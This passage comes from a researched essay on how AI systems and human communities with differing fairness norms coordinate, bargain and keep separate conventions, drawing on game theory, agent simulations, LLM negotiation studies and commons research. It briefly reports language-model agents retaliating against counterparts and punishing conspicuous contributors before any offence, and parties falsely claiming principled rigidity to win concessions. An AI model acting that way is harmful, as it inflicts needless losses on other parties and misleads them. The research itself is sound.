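3. If the moves fit a different welfare function, the agent treats this as a disagreement about norms and draws again from its set.
4. If the agent detects cheating instead, it punishes the counterpart.

The agent checks for a disagreement about norms before it punishes, so it does not mistake every unfamiliar norm for bad faith.

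Suppose both districts' systems accept both norms and pick one at random, with equal chances, after every mismatch. Each time, they have a one in two chance of matching, so they lose one round on average before they match. With *n* equally likely norms, they would lose *n* − 1 rounds on average. With ten norms, they would lose nine, which might be tolerable for an hourly pumping schedule but disastrous for an annual planting plan. Stastny and colleagues suggest speeding this up by having an agent give higher odds to the norms its counterpart is likely to hold.

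In the B and S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of acceptable norms did not overlap. One flexible agent was enough to prevent failure. In the new coin game, the pair that had scored 0.12 reached 0.69 or 0.91 when one agent became flexible, depending on which one, and 0.91 when both did. This fits the idea that a divided society can manage with limited moral agreement, since the agents needed only one norm that both could accept, even if their favourites differed.

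### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent ends up on a rigid agent's norm, which leaves it worse off than it would be with another flexible agent. If the first district's system accepts both norms and the second district's accepts only the worst-off rule, the first keeps drawing until it lands on S. The first district then gets 2 per round instead of the 3 it would average if both systems were flexible, while the second gains from being rigid, getting 2 instead of 1.5. If only the first district's system is rigid, they settle on B, where the first district gets 4 and the second gets 1.

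Each district therefore does best when its own system is rigid and the other district's is flexible. If both districts reason this way, both send rigid systems and get nothing. The districts have replaced a dispute about water schedules with a dispute about who should be flexible. This new dispute has the same structure as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

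A district could also gain from a bias that is hard to notice. Suppose the second district's system draws its favourite norm 90% of the time while the first district's draws evenly. The two systems still match in half of the rounds, so the bias causes no extra delay, but they settle on the second district's norm nine times out of ten. If both systems are this biased towards their own favourites, their chance of matching falls to 18% per round, and they lose between four and five rounds on average.

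Stastny and colleagues also prove that better design cannot remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose the first district's system follows a strategy for reaching B while the second district's follows a strategy for reaching S. The first district cannot get more than 2 from this mismatch. If it could, it would have a reason to abandon an agreement on S, so S would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second district cannot get more than 1. Even if the agents can talk first, an agent that reliably beats these limits against counterparts with other norms must give somebody a reason to exploit it.

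### How disagreement turns into punishment

In the repeated B and S game, agents with different norms waste round after round, but they do not retaliate. In the new coin game, Stastny and colleagues found that their tit-for-tat agents did retaliate, because they classified some of a counterpart's moves as cheating even though the counterpart was following an impartial welfare function. The researchers had designed the punishment to minimise the other agent's reward, and an agent could do this by refusing to collect coins, which left both with nothing.

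They also prove that, in certain repeated games, this can go on forever. Each agent cooperates until its counterpart departs from the pattern it expects, then permanently holds the counterpart's payoff down. This strategy is ideal when both agents share a norm, and the threat of punishment keeps their cooperation stable. If their norms differ, each sees the other depart from the expected pattern and starts to punish. The punishment makes things worse, and neither agent then gets more than it could have secured against an opponent set on harming it.

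For example, the second district's system might release extra water to its poorest farms in a dry week, as its norm allows. The first district's system records this as theft and shuts a gate. The second district's system then records the closed gate as a breach and shuts one of its own. Crops die in both districts, although each system only enforced what it was built to treat as fair.

Language-model agents can retaliate too. In a repeated game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the experimenters made one player suddenly defect. The other player, a language-model agent, retaliated but resumed cooperating once its opponent made a concession. Such forgiveness could stop a feud if one side concedes, but a party that believes it has done nothing wrong has little reason to concede. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could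 punish each other over their contributions to a common pot. This option raises cooperation among people, but it did not do so among the agents at any model size. Some agents punished the most conspicuous contributors from the first round, before anyone had done anything to deserve it.

### Fearon's causes of costly conflict

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines a similar puzzle about states. Because war destroys lives and wealth, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose the districts could go to court over water worth 10. Each has an even chance of winning all of it and would pay 1 in legal fees, so each expects to end up with 4. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each more than 4. An explanation of why they sue anyway must show what stops them from agreeing on such a split, which greed or the lack of anyone in charge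 does not do by itself.

Fearon's first explanation is private information. States know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they can gain by exaggerating them. Parties with different norms can also exaggerate how firmly those norms bind them. Since a rigid system does well against a flexible one, a district can gain by claiming that its members' principles rule out schedule B even if they would accept it. The other district cannot easily tell whether the claim is true. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests that language-model agents could make commitments to each other based on their values, but leaves open how to stop agents from falsely claiming principled commitments.

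He also argues that states cannot reach a deal, even one that both prefer to war, if one of them would later have a reason to break it and cannot commit itself not to. Parties without a common authority often rely on the threat of retaliation to enforce a deal, and this works only if they agree on what counts as a breach. The agents in the new coin game did not agree on this. Divergent norms probably do the most damage when parties try to enforce a deal, because each side can sincerely believe that the other broke it first. A river authority that defined breaches in advance could help even if it left both districts' norms unchanged.

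Fearon is less convinced by a further explanation, that some goods are indivisible, because parties can usually offer compensation, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. Where an issue seems indivisible, he thinks the cause is normally domestic politics or something similar, not the issue itself. Community norms can also make an issue seem indivisible. The districts can divide water, but if a community treats a spring as a sacred value, which it refuses to trade for material goods, an offer of compensation may only offend its members. Drawing lots might be acceptable, but the loser would then have to honour the result, which brings back the problem of commitment.

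In the B and S game, the systems fail because they have to act without first negotiating. None of the explanations above applies, since both systems know the payoffs, neither could gain by breaking an agreement, and a coin flip could divide the benefits. This kind of failure is the easiest to fix, at least for systems that can talk to each other.

### Tests with language models

Without communication, language models also struggle with games like B and S. In these games, often called Battle of the Sexes, both players want to match but prefer different options. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models chose the same option in 47% of such cases, about as often as two players choosing at random between two options. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of a single model beat a game-theoretic baseline in most two-player games, but open-weight models (those that anyone can download) fell below it in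 Battle of the Sexes. So giving both districts the same model would not guarantee that they coordinate. The agents in *FAIRGAME* (2025) tended to coordinate over repeated rounds, but much less so when their instructions gave them selfish personalities.

Agents bargain much better when they can communicate. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents played four rounds in which they shared a limited pool of resources, such as wood and stone, that each needed for its own private projects. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing for that round. In some pairs, each agent could send up to five messages before deciding. When the agents' interests conflicted most, these pairs earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18.0% for pairs that could not talk.

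Yao and colleagues also compared self-play with cross-play, and got quite different results from the 2021 experiments. When interests conflicted most, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint reward, while two copies of GPT-5 mini earned 68.2% and two copies of Sonnet earned 63.7%. Each of the other mixed pairs did at least as well as the better of its two same-model pairs. However, no mixed pair found the best joint plan as often as the better of its same-model pairs did. The mixed pairs gained mainly by overdrawing the pool less often.

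Nobody had given the models different norms, so this result does not show that different norms are harmless. The models may even have shared a norm, since they often failed by settling for an equal split when another division would have earned more in total. That habit could help two language models avoid disaster when bargaining over a river, but they might lose it if each district trained its own system to treat equal splits as wasteful or unjust.

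Even when language models agree, their deals are often poor or one-sided. In the buying and selling tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude came close to an efficient deal more often than other models, but only 21.2% of the time, and the deal was both efficient and fair in only 8.5% of cases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired models from different companies. Gemini-3-Pro split the gains almost evenly with a copy of itself, but took 66.7% of them as a buyer facing other companies' models. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. A community could therefore lose out because its base model bargains less firmly than its neighbour's, whatever norms the community has added.

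*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closest to testing explicit norms. In it, two agents debated how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent received texts on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The other had either no framework or instructions to discriminate by age, race and similar traits. The researchers ran 600 three-round debates using the older open models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

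The agents followed their frameworks only loosely. On expected survival, the researchers' utilitarian measure, an agent given utilitarian texts scored 5.17, while one given texts that favour the disadvantaged scored 5.54. Real systems may therefore diverge less neatly than the calculations for B and S assume. The results also hint that flexibility can make an agent's plan less fair by its own standard. The Rawlsian agent's plan met at least 0.668 of every patient's needs on average when its partner had no framework, but 0.593 when its partner was biased. The biased agent's own plan scored only 0.061 on the same measure.

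Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness can emerge from debate between agents. But each agent submitted its own final plan, and neither was penalised if the plans differed, so the experiment cannot show whether two norms would have prevented a deal. A closer test of the river problem would give two talking agents different impartial norms and reward them only if they agreed, but none of these experiments did both.

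### Limiting the damage without a shared norm

Two systems might be able to avoid the worst result without agreeing on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers programs that can read each other's code before they act, such as two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each assistant's owner prefers a different time, but both would accept a third. Each assistant may still insist on its owner's preferred time because its owner expected the other side to give way, and then no meeting takes place.

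Their solution is to add a renegotiation rule to each program. The program first works out what would happen if both sides stuck to their original demands. If that result is wasteful and both programs contain the same rule for improving on it, they switch to the improvement, such as the third meeting time. Otherwise each sticks to its original demand.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side should be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff from any efficient deal. One assumption is that the other side will not punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. For the river, this would guarantee the first district 2 and the second district 1. A draw with equal chances of B, S and no joint plan would achieve this on average. It would waste a third of the harvests, but neither district would risk a worse deal by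 accepting it, since every efficient deal pays each of them at least that much. However, real districts may not let their rivals read their systems' code, and a language model's behaviour is hard to predict even with full access to it.

Another approach is to make failed bargaining less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to redirect threats. Suppose the first district threatens to flood the second district's fields with its stored water unless the second accepts B. The second district could build its system to respond to a threat to pour that water into the sea exactly as it would respond to the threat of flooding. The first district could then threaten to pour the water into the sea, with the same effect and at the same loss to itself. If it carried out that threat, the fields would stay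 dry.

The researchers tested the idea on 101 scenarios in which a threat to burn money replaced a harmful one. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which a model detects the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary threat and responds to the translation in a fresh context. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. But the threatening party has to believe that the system cares about the substitute, or it will go back to threatening the fields.

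## When separate conventions survive contact between groups

Conventions between groups form more slowly than a single bargain between two systems, over many meetings in which members repeat what works and drop what doesn't. Researchers use mathematical models and simulations of this process to work out when groups in contact keep their own conventions, when one convention takes over, and when a population breaks into groups that no longer deal with each other.

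### A worked example

Suppose many irrigation districts trade water through a shared canal. The hill districts' systems book canal space by the hour, and the valley districts' systems book it by volume. A booking is worth 2 to a hill district if both sides book by the hour, which suits its records, and 1 if both book by volume. If the sides use different methods, the booking fails and is worth nothing. A share *m* of each hill district's bookings is with valley districts, which never change their method.

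A hill district that keeps the hourly method succeeds only with other hill districts, so it averages 2(1 − *m*) per booking. If it switches while the other hill districts don't, it succeeds only with valley districts and averages *m*. Keeping the hourly method gives the higher average as long as *m* is below two thirds. If all districts trade with each other at random, *m* is the valley districts' share of the population, so the hourly method survives only if hill districts make up more than a third. A much smaller group can keep its convention if it trades enough among its own members.

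Now suppose a system can learn both methods, but doing so lowers its average per booking by *k*. It books by the hour with hill districts and by volume with valley districts, and averages 2 − *m* − *k*. This is better than using only the hourly method when *m* is above *k*, and better than switching when *m* is below 1 − *k*/2. The table shows the averages when *k* is 0.2.

| Share of bookings with outsiders | Keep own method | Switch | Use both |
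|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Translation can preserve a convention that would otherwise disappear when groups come into contact. The hourly method lasts until outsiders account for 90% of bookings with translation, compared with 67% without it.

This result assumes that hill districts insist on the hourly method among themselves. If they also accommodate a hill district that has abandoned it, that district earns 1 from every booking, and abandoning the method becomes the better choice once *m* exceeds 80%. Translation also burdens the smaller group more. Suppose hill districts are 15% of the population and the valley districts' payoffs mirror theirs. A valley district then meets a hill district in only 15% of its bookings, so it has no reason to give up 0.2 to learn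 the hourly method, and the hill districts do all the translating.

### Groups with incompatible preferences

In the canal example, neither side gains anything from a mismatch. In the simulation in *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* (Helbing, Yu and colleagues, 2014), an agent can still gain from a mismatch by doing what it prefers. Agents fill a grid, and each prefers one of two behaviours. An agent scores *B* for doing what it prefers, whatever its partner does, and *A* for matching its partner. After a meeting, it may copy a higher-scoring agent nearby that shares its preference. It also changes its behaviour at random about 1% of the time.

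The researchers varied the ratio of *B* to *A*, the sizes of the two groups, the distance over which agents interact, and how many agents start out doing what they prefer. If a share *s* of an agent's neighbours behave as it prefers, it earns *B* + *sA* by doing the same and (1 − *s*)*A* by switching. Switching earns more if *B*/*A* is less than 1 − 2*s*. So if *B* is half of *A*, a minority has reason to give up its norm when it makes up less than a quarter of the population.

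If *A* and *B* are both 1, an agent gets 2 from a match on its own norm and 1 from a match on the other norm, as in the canal example. Here, though, even the smallest minority has no reason to switch, because an agent that follows its own norm still gets 1 when its partner does something else. The payoff from a mismatch can therefore matter as much as the size of a group. A Jewish shopkeeper who closes on Saturdays still values closing when customers would like to come in, while a booking in the wrong format is useless to everybody. By this reasoning, norms that people value for their own sake should survive contact better than pure conventions.

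Which norm takes over also depends on how many agents in each group start with their preferred behaviour. Helbing and colleagues simulated a population in which 80% of agents preferred one behaviour and *B* was half of *A*. When half of each group started with its preferred behaviour, the majority's norm took over. When 90% of the minority but only 25% of the majority started with their preferred behaviour, the minority's norm took over. The average payoff was then higher than before either norm took over, but lower than under the majority's norm.

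These results came from agents that could interact over long distances. When agents interacted only with close neighbours, they formed patches of uniform behaviour with sharp borders. The borders kept moving, and Helbing and colleagues point out that one norm could still take over the whole grid after a very long time, so coexistence in such a model may be temporary.

*Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2010) models how payoffs and relative power affect the behaviour of two groups with incompatible preferences. Behaviours with high payoffs spread by imitation within each group. When following one's own preference always gives the higher payoff, each group keeps its own subculture. When matching others gives a higher payoff, a shared norm usually emerges, but two subcultures can persist if the groups are about equally strong and equally committed at the start. In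 Prisoner's Dilemmas, everyone ends up uncooperative by their own group's standards. In games like Chicken, gradual changes in the payoffs can make a weaker group suddenly abandon the stronger group's preferred behaviour, which Helbing and Johansson call a revolution.

### Friends, opponents and local cultures

People may also want to be different from certain other people. In *Coexistence of Social Norms based on In- and Out-group Interactions*, Fent, Groeber and Schweitzer (2007) gave each of 900 agents a behaviour between 0 and 1. At every step, each agent shifted its behaviour towards that of its in-group and away from that of its out-group, while trying to stay close to its previous behaviour. They varied how likely an agent was to have in-group and out-group members nearby and far away.

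All agents quickly settled near 0.5 when neighbours had a 60% chance of a friendly tie, but they formed about three clusters when the chance was 40%. In another run, agents had roughly five times as many friends as opponents nearby, and roughly five times as many opponents as friends further away. About a third ended up at each extreme, with the rest spread in between.

In the run with three clusters, almost all agents had moved close to 0.5 after two steps but had visibly drifted apart again by step 50. Two communities' systems that grow more alike in a short trial might likewise drift apart later. Fent and colleagues chose interesting cases rather than searching systematically, so their simulations show that several norms can coexist stably, but not how often they would.

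Contact can also stop altogether. Groeber, Schweitzer and Press (2009), in *How groups can foster consensus*, wanted to explain local business cultures such as Frankfurt's, where banks avoid hiring each other's staff, and Silicon Valley's, where competitors openly exchange ideas. They started from a standard model in which two firms meet at random and deal with each other, becoming more alike, only if their behaviour differs by less than a threshold. They added a desire to keep past partners, so that a firm judges whether it can deal with another by an average of its own behaviour and its partners'.

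They varied the threshold and ran each setting 5,000 times. When the threshold was low, meaning firms tolerated little difference, ties to past partners made consensus more likely. A few such ties could hold two diverging clusters together long enough for them to merge. When the threshold was high, the same ties made full consensus less likely, because most firms converged so fast that they left a few extreme ones behind. Where consensus failed, firms split into clusters. All the firms in a cluster behaved alike, and they differed too much from firms in other clusters to deal with them.

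Such a split is harmless if the clusters don't need each other. For communities on the same river, it would mean they had failed to agree, even if each community was orderly internally.

### The need to coordinate and resistance to change

A group's convention comes under pressure when members need to coordinate with outsiders, but their need to coordinate with each other protects it, even when a better one is available. De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Understanding Norm Change*, modelled a population with an old norm worth *a* and a new norm worth more, *b*. A number *c* between 0 and 1 measures how much an agent's payoff depends on matching its partner. In each round, strategies with above-average payoffs spread.

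The first agent to adopt the new norm meets only followers of the old one and earns (1 − *c*)*b*. The old norm is therefore stable if *c* is at least (*b* − *a*)/*b*. A new norm that is 25% better cannot spread once *c* reaches 0.2, and even one that is twice as good cannot spread once *c* reaches 0.5. Below the threshold the population switches, but the change starts more slowly when *c* is higher.

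De and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 2,500 agents on a grid and swapped the values of the two norms partway through. In other simulations, where the values swapped every 75 rounds and the agents' willingness to experiment could evolve, populations with a high need to coordinate evolved to experiment very little.

A tightly knit community's convention could look secure until shortly before it collapses. *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (De, Nau and colleagues, 2018) models agents who weigh their own payoff against the benefit of conforming. It varies the weight they give to conformity and how sharply the benefit of conforming depends on being in the majority. When that dependence is very sharp, a better norm that starts out in the minority can spread only if agents give conformity less than half of the total weight. Conformist populations are slower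 to begin changing, but once the new norm has a majority, they change faster than individualistic ones because conformity then works in its favour.

### Committed minorities

In the canal example, a minority of less than a third gives up its convention because its members switch when switching benefits them. A minority that never switches can instead lead the majority to change. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated populations in which ordinary agents adopt whichever of two conventions they have seen more often among their neighbours, counting the current step and a number of past ones. Committed agents always use the newer convention, and some of them can move by swapping places with a neighbour.

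The researchers varied how often the committed agents moved, how much the ordinary agents remembered, and how the network connected them. Committed agents that stayed put had to make up roughly 25% of the population to win over the rest, but if they moved even slightly, about a tenth of that share was enough. Longer memories raised the threshold, while longer simulations lowered it. In many settings, the whole population converted if the simulation ran long enough.

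These ordinary agents had no preferences, so only habit made them resist. Helbing and colleagues gave their agents preferences, and a minority then had to start out much more committed than the majority to win. Still, an AI system with fixed instructions that deals with customers in hundreds of communities is more like a mobile, committed agent than most people are. One company's systems could perhaps shift a convention that many communities share, even if they handled only a small part of those communities' dealings. The communities would be most at risk of this if their own systems learned from every exchange. Shymanski and colleagues note that committed minorities have also tipped populations of language-model agents into new conventions.

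### Why minorities can get worse terms

A group can keep its conventions among its own members and still get poor terms from outsiders. Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor have studied how this can happen without prejudice or any difference in ability. In their game, two people divide 10 units, and each demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands total 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both do badly. Two groups can settle on demanding 5 each, or one group can learn to demand 6 while the other learns to demand 4.

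Bruner shows in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* that group size alone can make the unequal outcome more likely to favour the majority. If the minority is 20% of the population and people meet at random, minority members meet the majority in 80% of their interactions, while majority members meet the minority in only 20% of theirs. Minority members therefore learn to deal with the majority much faster than majority members learn to deal with them. This imbalance remains even if people spend more time with their own group. If everybody has a fifth fewer meetings with outsiders, the figures fall to 64% and 16%, and the minority still meets outsiders four times as often.

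Learning fast is a disadvantage here because early experience favours low demands. Suppose that before any convention has formed, partners demand 4, 5 and 6 equally often, and a failed division leaves both sides with nothing. Demanding 4 always succeeds and yields 4. Demanding 5 yields 3.33 on average, and demanding 6 yields 2. The faster learners move towards demanding 4, and the slower group then learns that it can demand 6. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares this to a game of Chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the other, who can still turn, has to swerve.

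The advantage can reverse. O'Connor reports that in this kind of model the faster-learning group tends to do better if the low demand is below 3. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, for example, the same calculation gives averages of 2, 3.33 and 2.67. The low demand is the worst choice, so fast learners move away from it first. Losses from conflict also affect which group does better. In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022), majorities do better when these losses are large and minorities do better when they are small, probably because large losses lead the faster learners to back down.

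The effect also depends on how people learn. In Bruner's model, it disappears if both groups update at the same rate by choosing the best reply to current behaviour. It returns if the same number of people from each group update at a time, because that number is a larger fraction of the minority. O'Connor also finds the effect in simulations where agents respond to a limited memory of past meetings. It is stronger there if the agents dislike risk or if existing norms disadvantage the minority.

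Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin ran 14 laboratory trials with 112 human participants. Members of minority groups ended up with less, though the researchers call the results suggestive.

Groups can adapt at different speeds for reasons other than their size. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025), which models how scientists order authors' names, attributes this to differences in what the two sides have at stake. According to the paper, this could even lead fields with powerful senior researchers to adopt norms that favour junior ones. Similarly, if a small community retrained its system every week on recent deals while a large provider changed its model twice a year, the community's system might keep adjusting to the provider's demands, which would hardly change.

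### Enforcement, institutions and updates

In most of these models, conventions change only because individuals respond to their own experience or copy others. Real communities also punish people deliberately. Helbing and colleagues added punishment between individuals to their model, in settings where *B* was larger than *A* and both behaviours would normally have coexisted. They compared agents that fined anyone who behaved differently from them with agents that fined anyone who departed from their private preference. Fining different behaviour produced a single norm more effectively, probably because agents that had conformed against their own preference then pressured others to do the same. When fines grew with the size of the local majority, a norm could spread from a cluster that had formed by chance. That norm survived after the researchers cut the fines to a quarter of their original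 size.

So coexistence that looks stable when everybody follows their own interests may not last under enforcement. But the model has no police or courts, and Shymanski and colleagues leave out sanctions, institutions and differences in authority. Institutions could also help separate conventions coexist. In the Nautilus interview *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor recommends explicit social rules that stop such inequities from mattering. For instance, a canal authority could require every system to accept bookings both by the hour and by volume, which would spread the work of translation over both groups.

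The models also assume that individuals change one at a time, whereas a software maker can update all its systems at once. In the canal example, a hill district that switches alone loses its bookings with other hill districts, so the hourly method survives until *m* reaches two thirds. If the maker switches all the hill districts' systems together, every booking earns 1, which is better than keeping the hourly method once *m* passes one half. When outsiders account for 60% of bookings, no hill district would switch on its own, but a maker who wanted to maximise the districts' average payoff would switch them all.

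The maker could also enable every system to use both methods. If this cost 0.2 per booking, it would be better than switching every system to booking by volume until outsiders made up 80% of bookings. Software may lower the cost of translation further, since a maker can write a converter once and copy it to every district.

Copying can also put a convention at risk. A company can add thousands of identical agents in a day and so raise the share of meetings in which a community's systems face an outside convention. The models leave this out because they keep group sizes fixed. If both groups' systems share a base model, an update to that model could also change both conventions at once, without either community choosing the change.

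## Studies of human communities with different norms

Unlike simulated agents, people in real communities have relatives and courts, and many of these communities have lived for generations beside people whose rules they do not share. Evidence on how they coexist comes from bargaining experiments, field studies of shared water and forests, surveys taken during a violent conflict, and the history of law.

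### How far ideas of fairness differ

*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) compared fairness norms in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Its main tool was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise neither gets anything. Each of the 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages.

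If people cared only about money and expected the same of others, proposers would offer the smallest possible amount and responders would accept it. Proposers rarely made such low offers in any of the societies. University students' average offers are usually 40% to 45%. In the 15 societies, average offers ranged from about 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru to 57% among the whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia.

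Responders also differed between communities. The Machiguenga refused only one offer, although more than three quarters of their offers were below 30%. Hadza foragers in Tanzania refused 9 of 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. People there gain status by giving, and a large unrequested gift leaves the receiver in debt, which may be why they refused generous offers.

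If people kept to these habits with strangers from another society, some pairs would often fail to reach a deal. A Hadza responder would reject the common Machiguenga offer of 15% roughly four times in ten. With the roles swapped, a deal would be almost certain. Similarly, the two norms of the trained agents in the new coin game clashed much more in one arrangement of roles than in the other.

Age, sex, schooling and wealth did not help predict people's offers once the researchers accounted for each person's group. Offers were higher in societies that relied more on markets and on cooperation beyond the family. Those two factors accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies, though the researchers ranked the societies by their own judgement and could not tell what caused what.

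Some neighbours kept different norms despite close contact. In Chile, Mapuche farmers and other Chileans have lived side by side and intermarried for over a century. In a game where players contributed to a common pot, the Mapuche gave about a third of their money and their neighbours gave 58%, although only 12 people from each group played. The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo, in Ecuador, also intermarry. When a researcher paired them at random for the ultimatum game, Achuar proposers offered 43% of the money on average and Quichua proposers offered 25%. Responders still refused only 2 of the 29 offers.

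So neighbours can have very different norms and still make deals. But the less generous group, the Quichua, did better. Their proposers kept three quarters of the money, while Achuar proposers kept little more than half. The deals also depended on responders accepting low offers. If they had refused them as often as the Hadza did, the same difference in norms would have cost both sides money.

### Shared water, fish and forests

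Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people who shared a forest or a river had managed it themselves. Many scholars had assumed that such users would ruin the resource unless the state took over or somebody owned it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared the arrangements that had lasted. Their rules differed, but they had more general similarities, which she summarised in eight design principles.

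The acequias of the Taos Valley in New Mexico follow several of these design principles. An acequia is an irrigation channel and also the community of farmers who run it. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, describe how the members share water. In a good year, each member gets water, and owes work and other contributions, in proportion to the land they own. In a drought, the members change the rule so that everybody gets enough to survive. They also water one section of the system at a time, which makes it easy to see when somebody takes water out of turn.

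Acequias take their disputes with each other to outside courts, as they have done under several national governments. Agreements they reached in territorial probate courts more than a century ago are still the basis for sharing water.

The two irrigation districts could borrow the drought rule. They could share the river by one district's norm in wet years and by the other's in dry years, and agree in advance on what counts as a dry year. This would be harder for them than for an acequia, whose members already accept both rules.

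Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of the design principles and coded 77 cases. They split three principles in two, which gives the 11 features in the table. A case supports a feature if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed.

| Feature | Cases that support it | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| Clear physical boundaries | 29 | 13 |
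| Rules that suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 20 | 2 |
| Users can help change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 25 | 11 |
| Quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes | 32 | 10 |
| Government respects users' right to make rules | 35 | 16 |
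| Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 34 | 17 |

Every feature has at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The strongest support is for monitors who answer to the users and for benefits that match contributions. But these are correlations, and causation can run the other way. In one Indian study, forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in poor condition.

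Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases. They counted a case as successful only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users had avoided problems of conflict and trust. They argue that very little can be inferred from any one feature, and that success requires several together. Successful cases had 8.7 of the 11 features on average, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. For water, fish and forests alike, it was important that rules suited local conditions and that benefits matched contributions. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move around, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place, such as forests or water in a canal.

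Most of these cases involve a community managing its own resource, so they are better evidence of what holds a community together than of how two communities get along. The features in the last two rows of the table deal most directly with outsiders and larger systems, and they have the weakest support.

Still, some of the failures came from dealings with outsiders. In Nepal, the municipality of Dhulikhel banned villagers from taking anything from a forest where custom had let them collect fallen twigs and leaf litter. Most villagers disobeyed the ban and put heavy pressure on the forest. At Chilika Lake in India, newcomers began to compete with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and the two groups had no accessible way to settle their dispute. It turned violent in 1999, and four people were shot.

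These cases suggest that communities need their own rules and a place to take disputes with other communities. Polycentric governance can provide both. The members of each acequia decide how to share its water, and a court settles disputes between acequias without making them adopt the same rule. Boundaries between communities can also be flexible. Herding groups in the African Sahel have overlapping zones and negotiate access to them as needed.

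### When payment makes a conflict worse

An outside court or a better offer can help when people are willing to trade. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied people who were unwilling to trade. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

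The researchers asked for reactions to hypothetical two-state peace deals. In each experiment, a third of the participants saw a deal with a painful compromise. Another third saw the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side instead.

| Participants | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
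| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their sacred right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the refugees' right of return but admits none of them | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
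| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

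All the participants opposed compromise on these issues. Some, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, also rejected any trade, however much their people would gain. The absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees. The others had a strong preference but did not rule out every trade.

The added benefit made the non-absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence against the deal, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. A promise of peace and prosperity backfired in the same way that money did.

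Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' opposition, even though they added nothing material. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students by about half, and the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack among the refugees by about half. Among the settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by three quarters. The concessions did not make people more confident that a deal would succeed, so people were probably responding to the acknowledgement itself.

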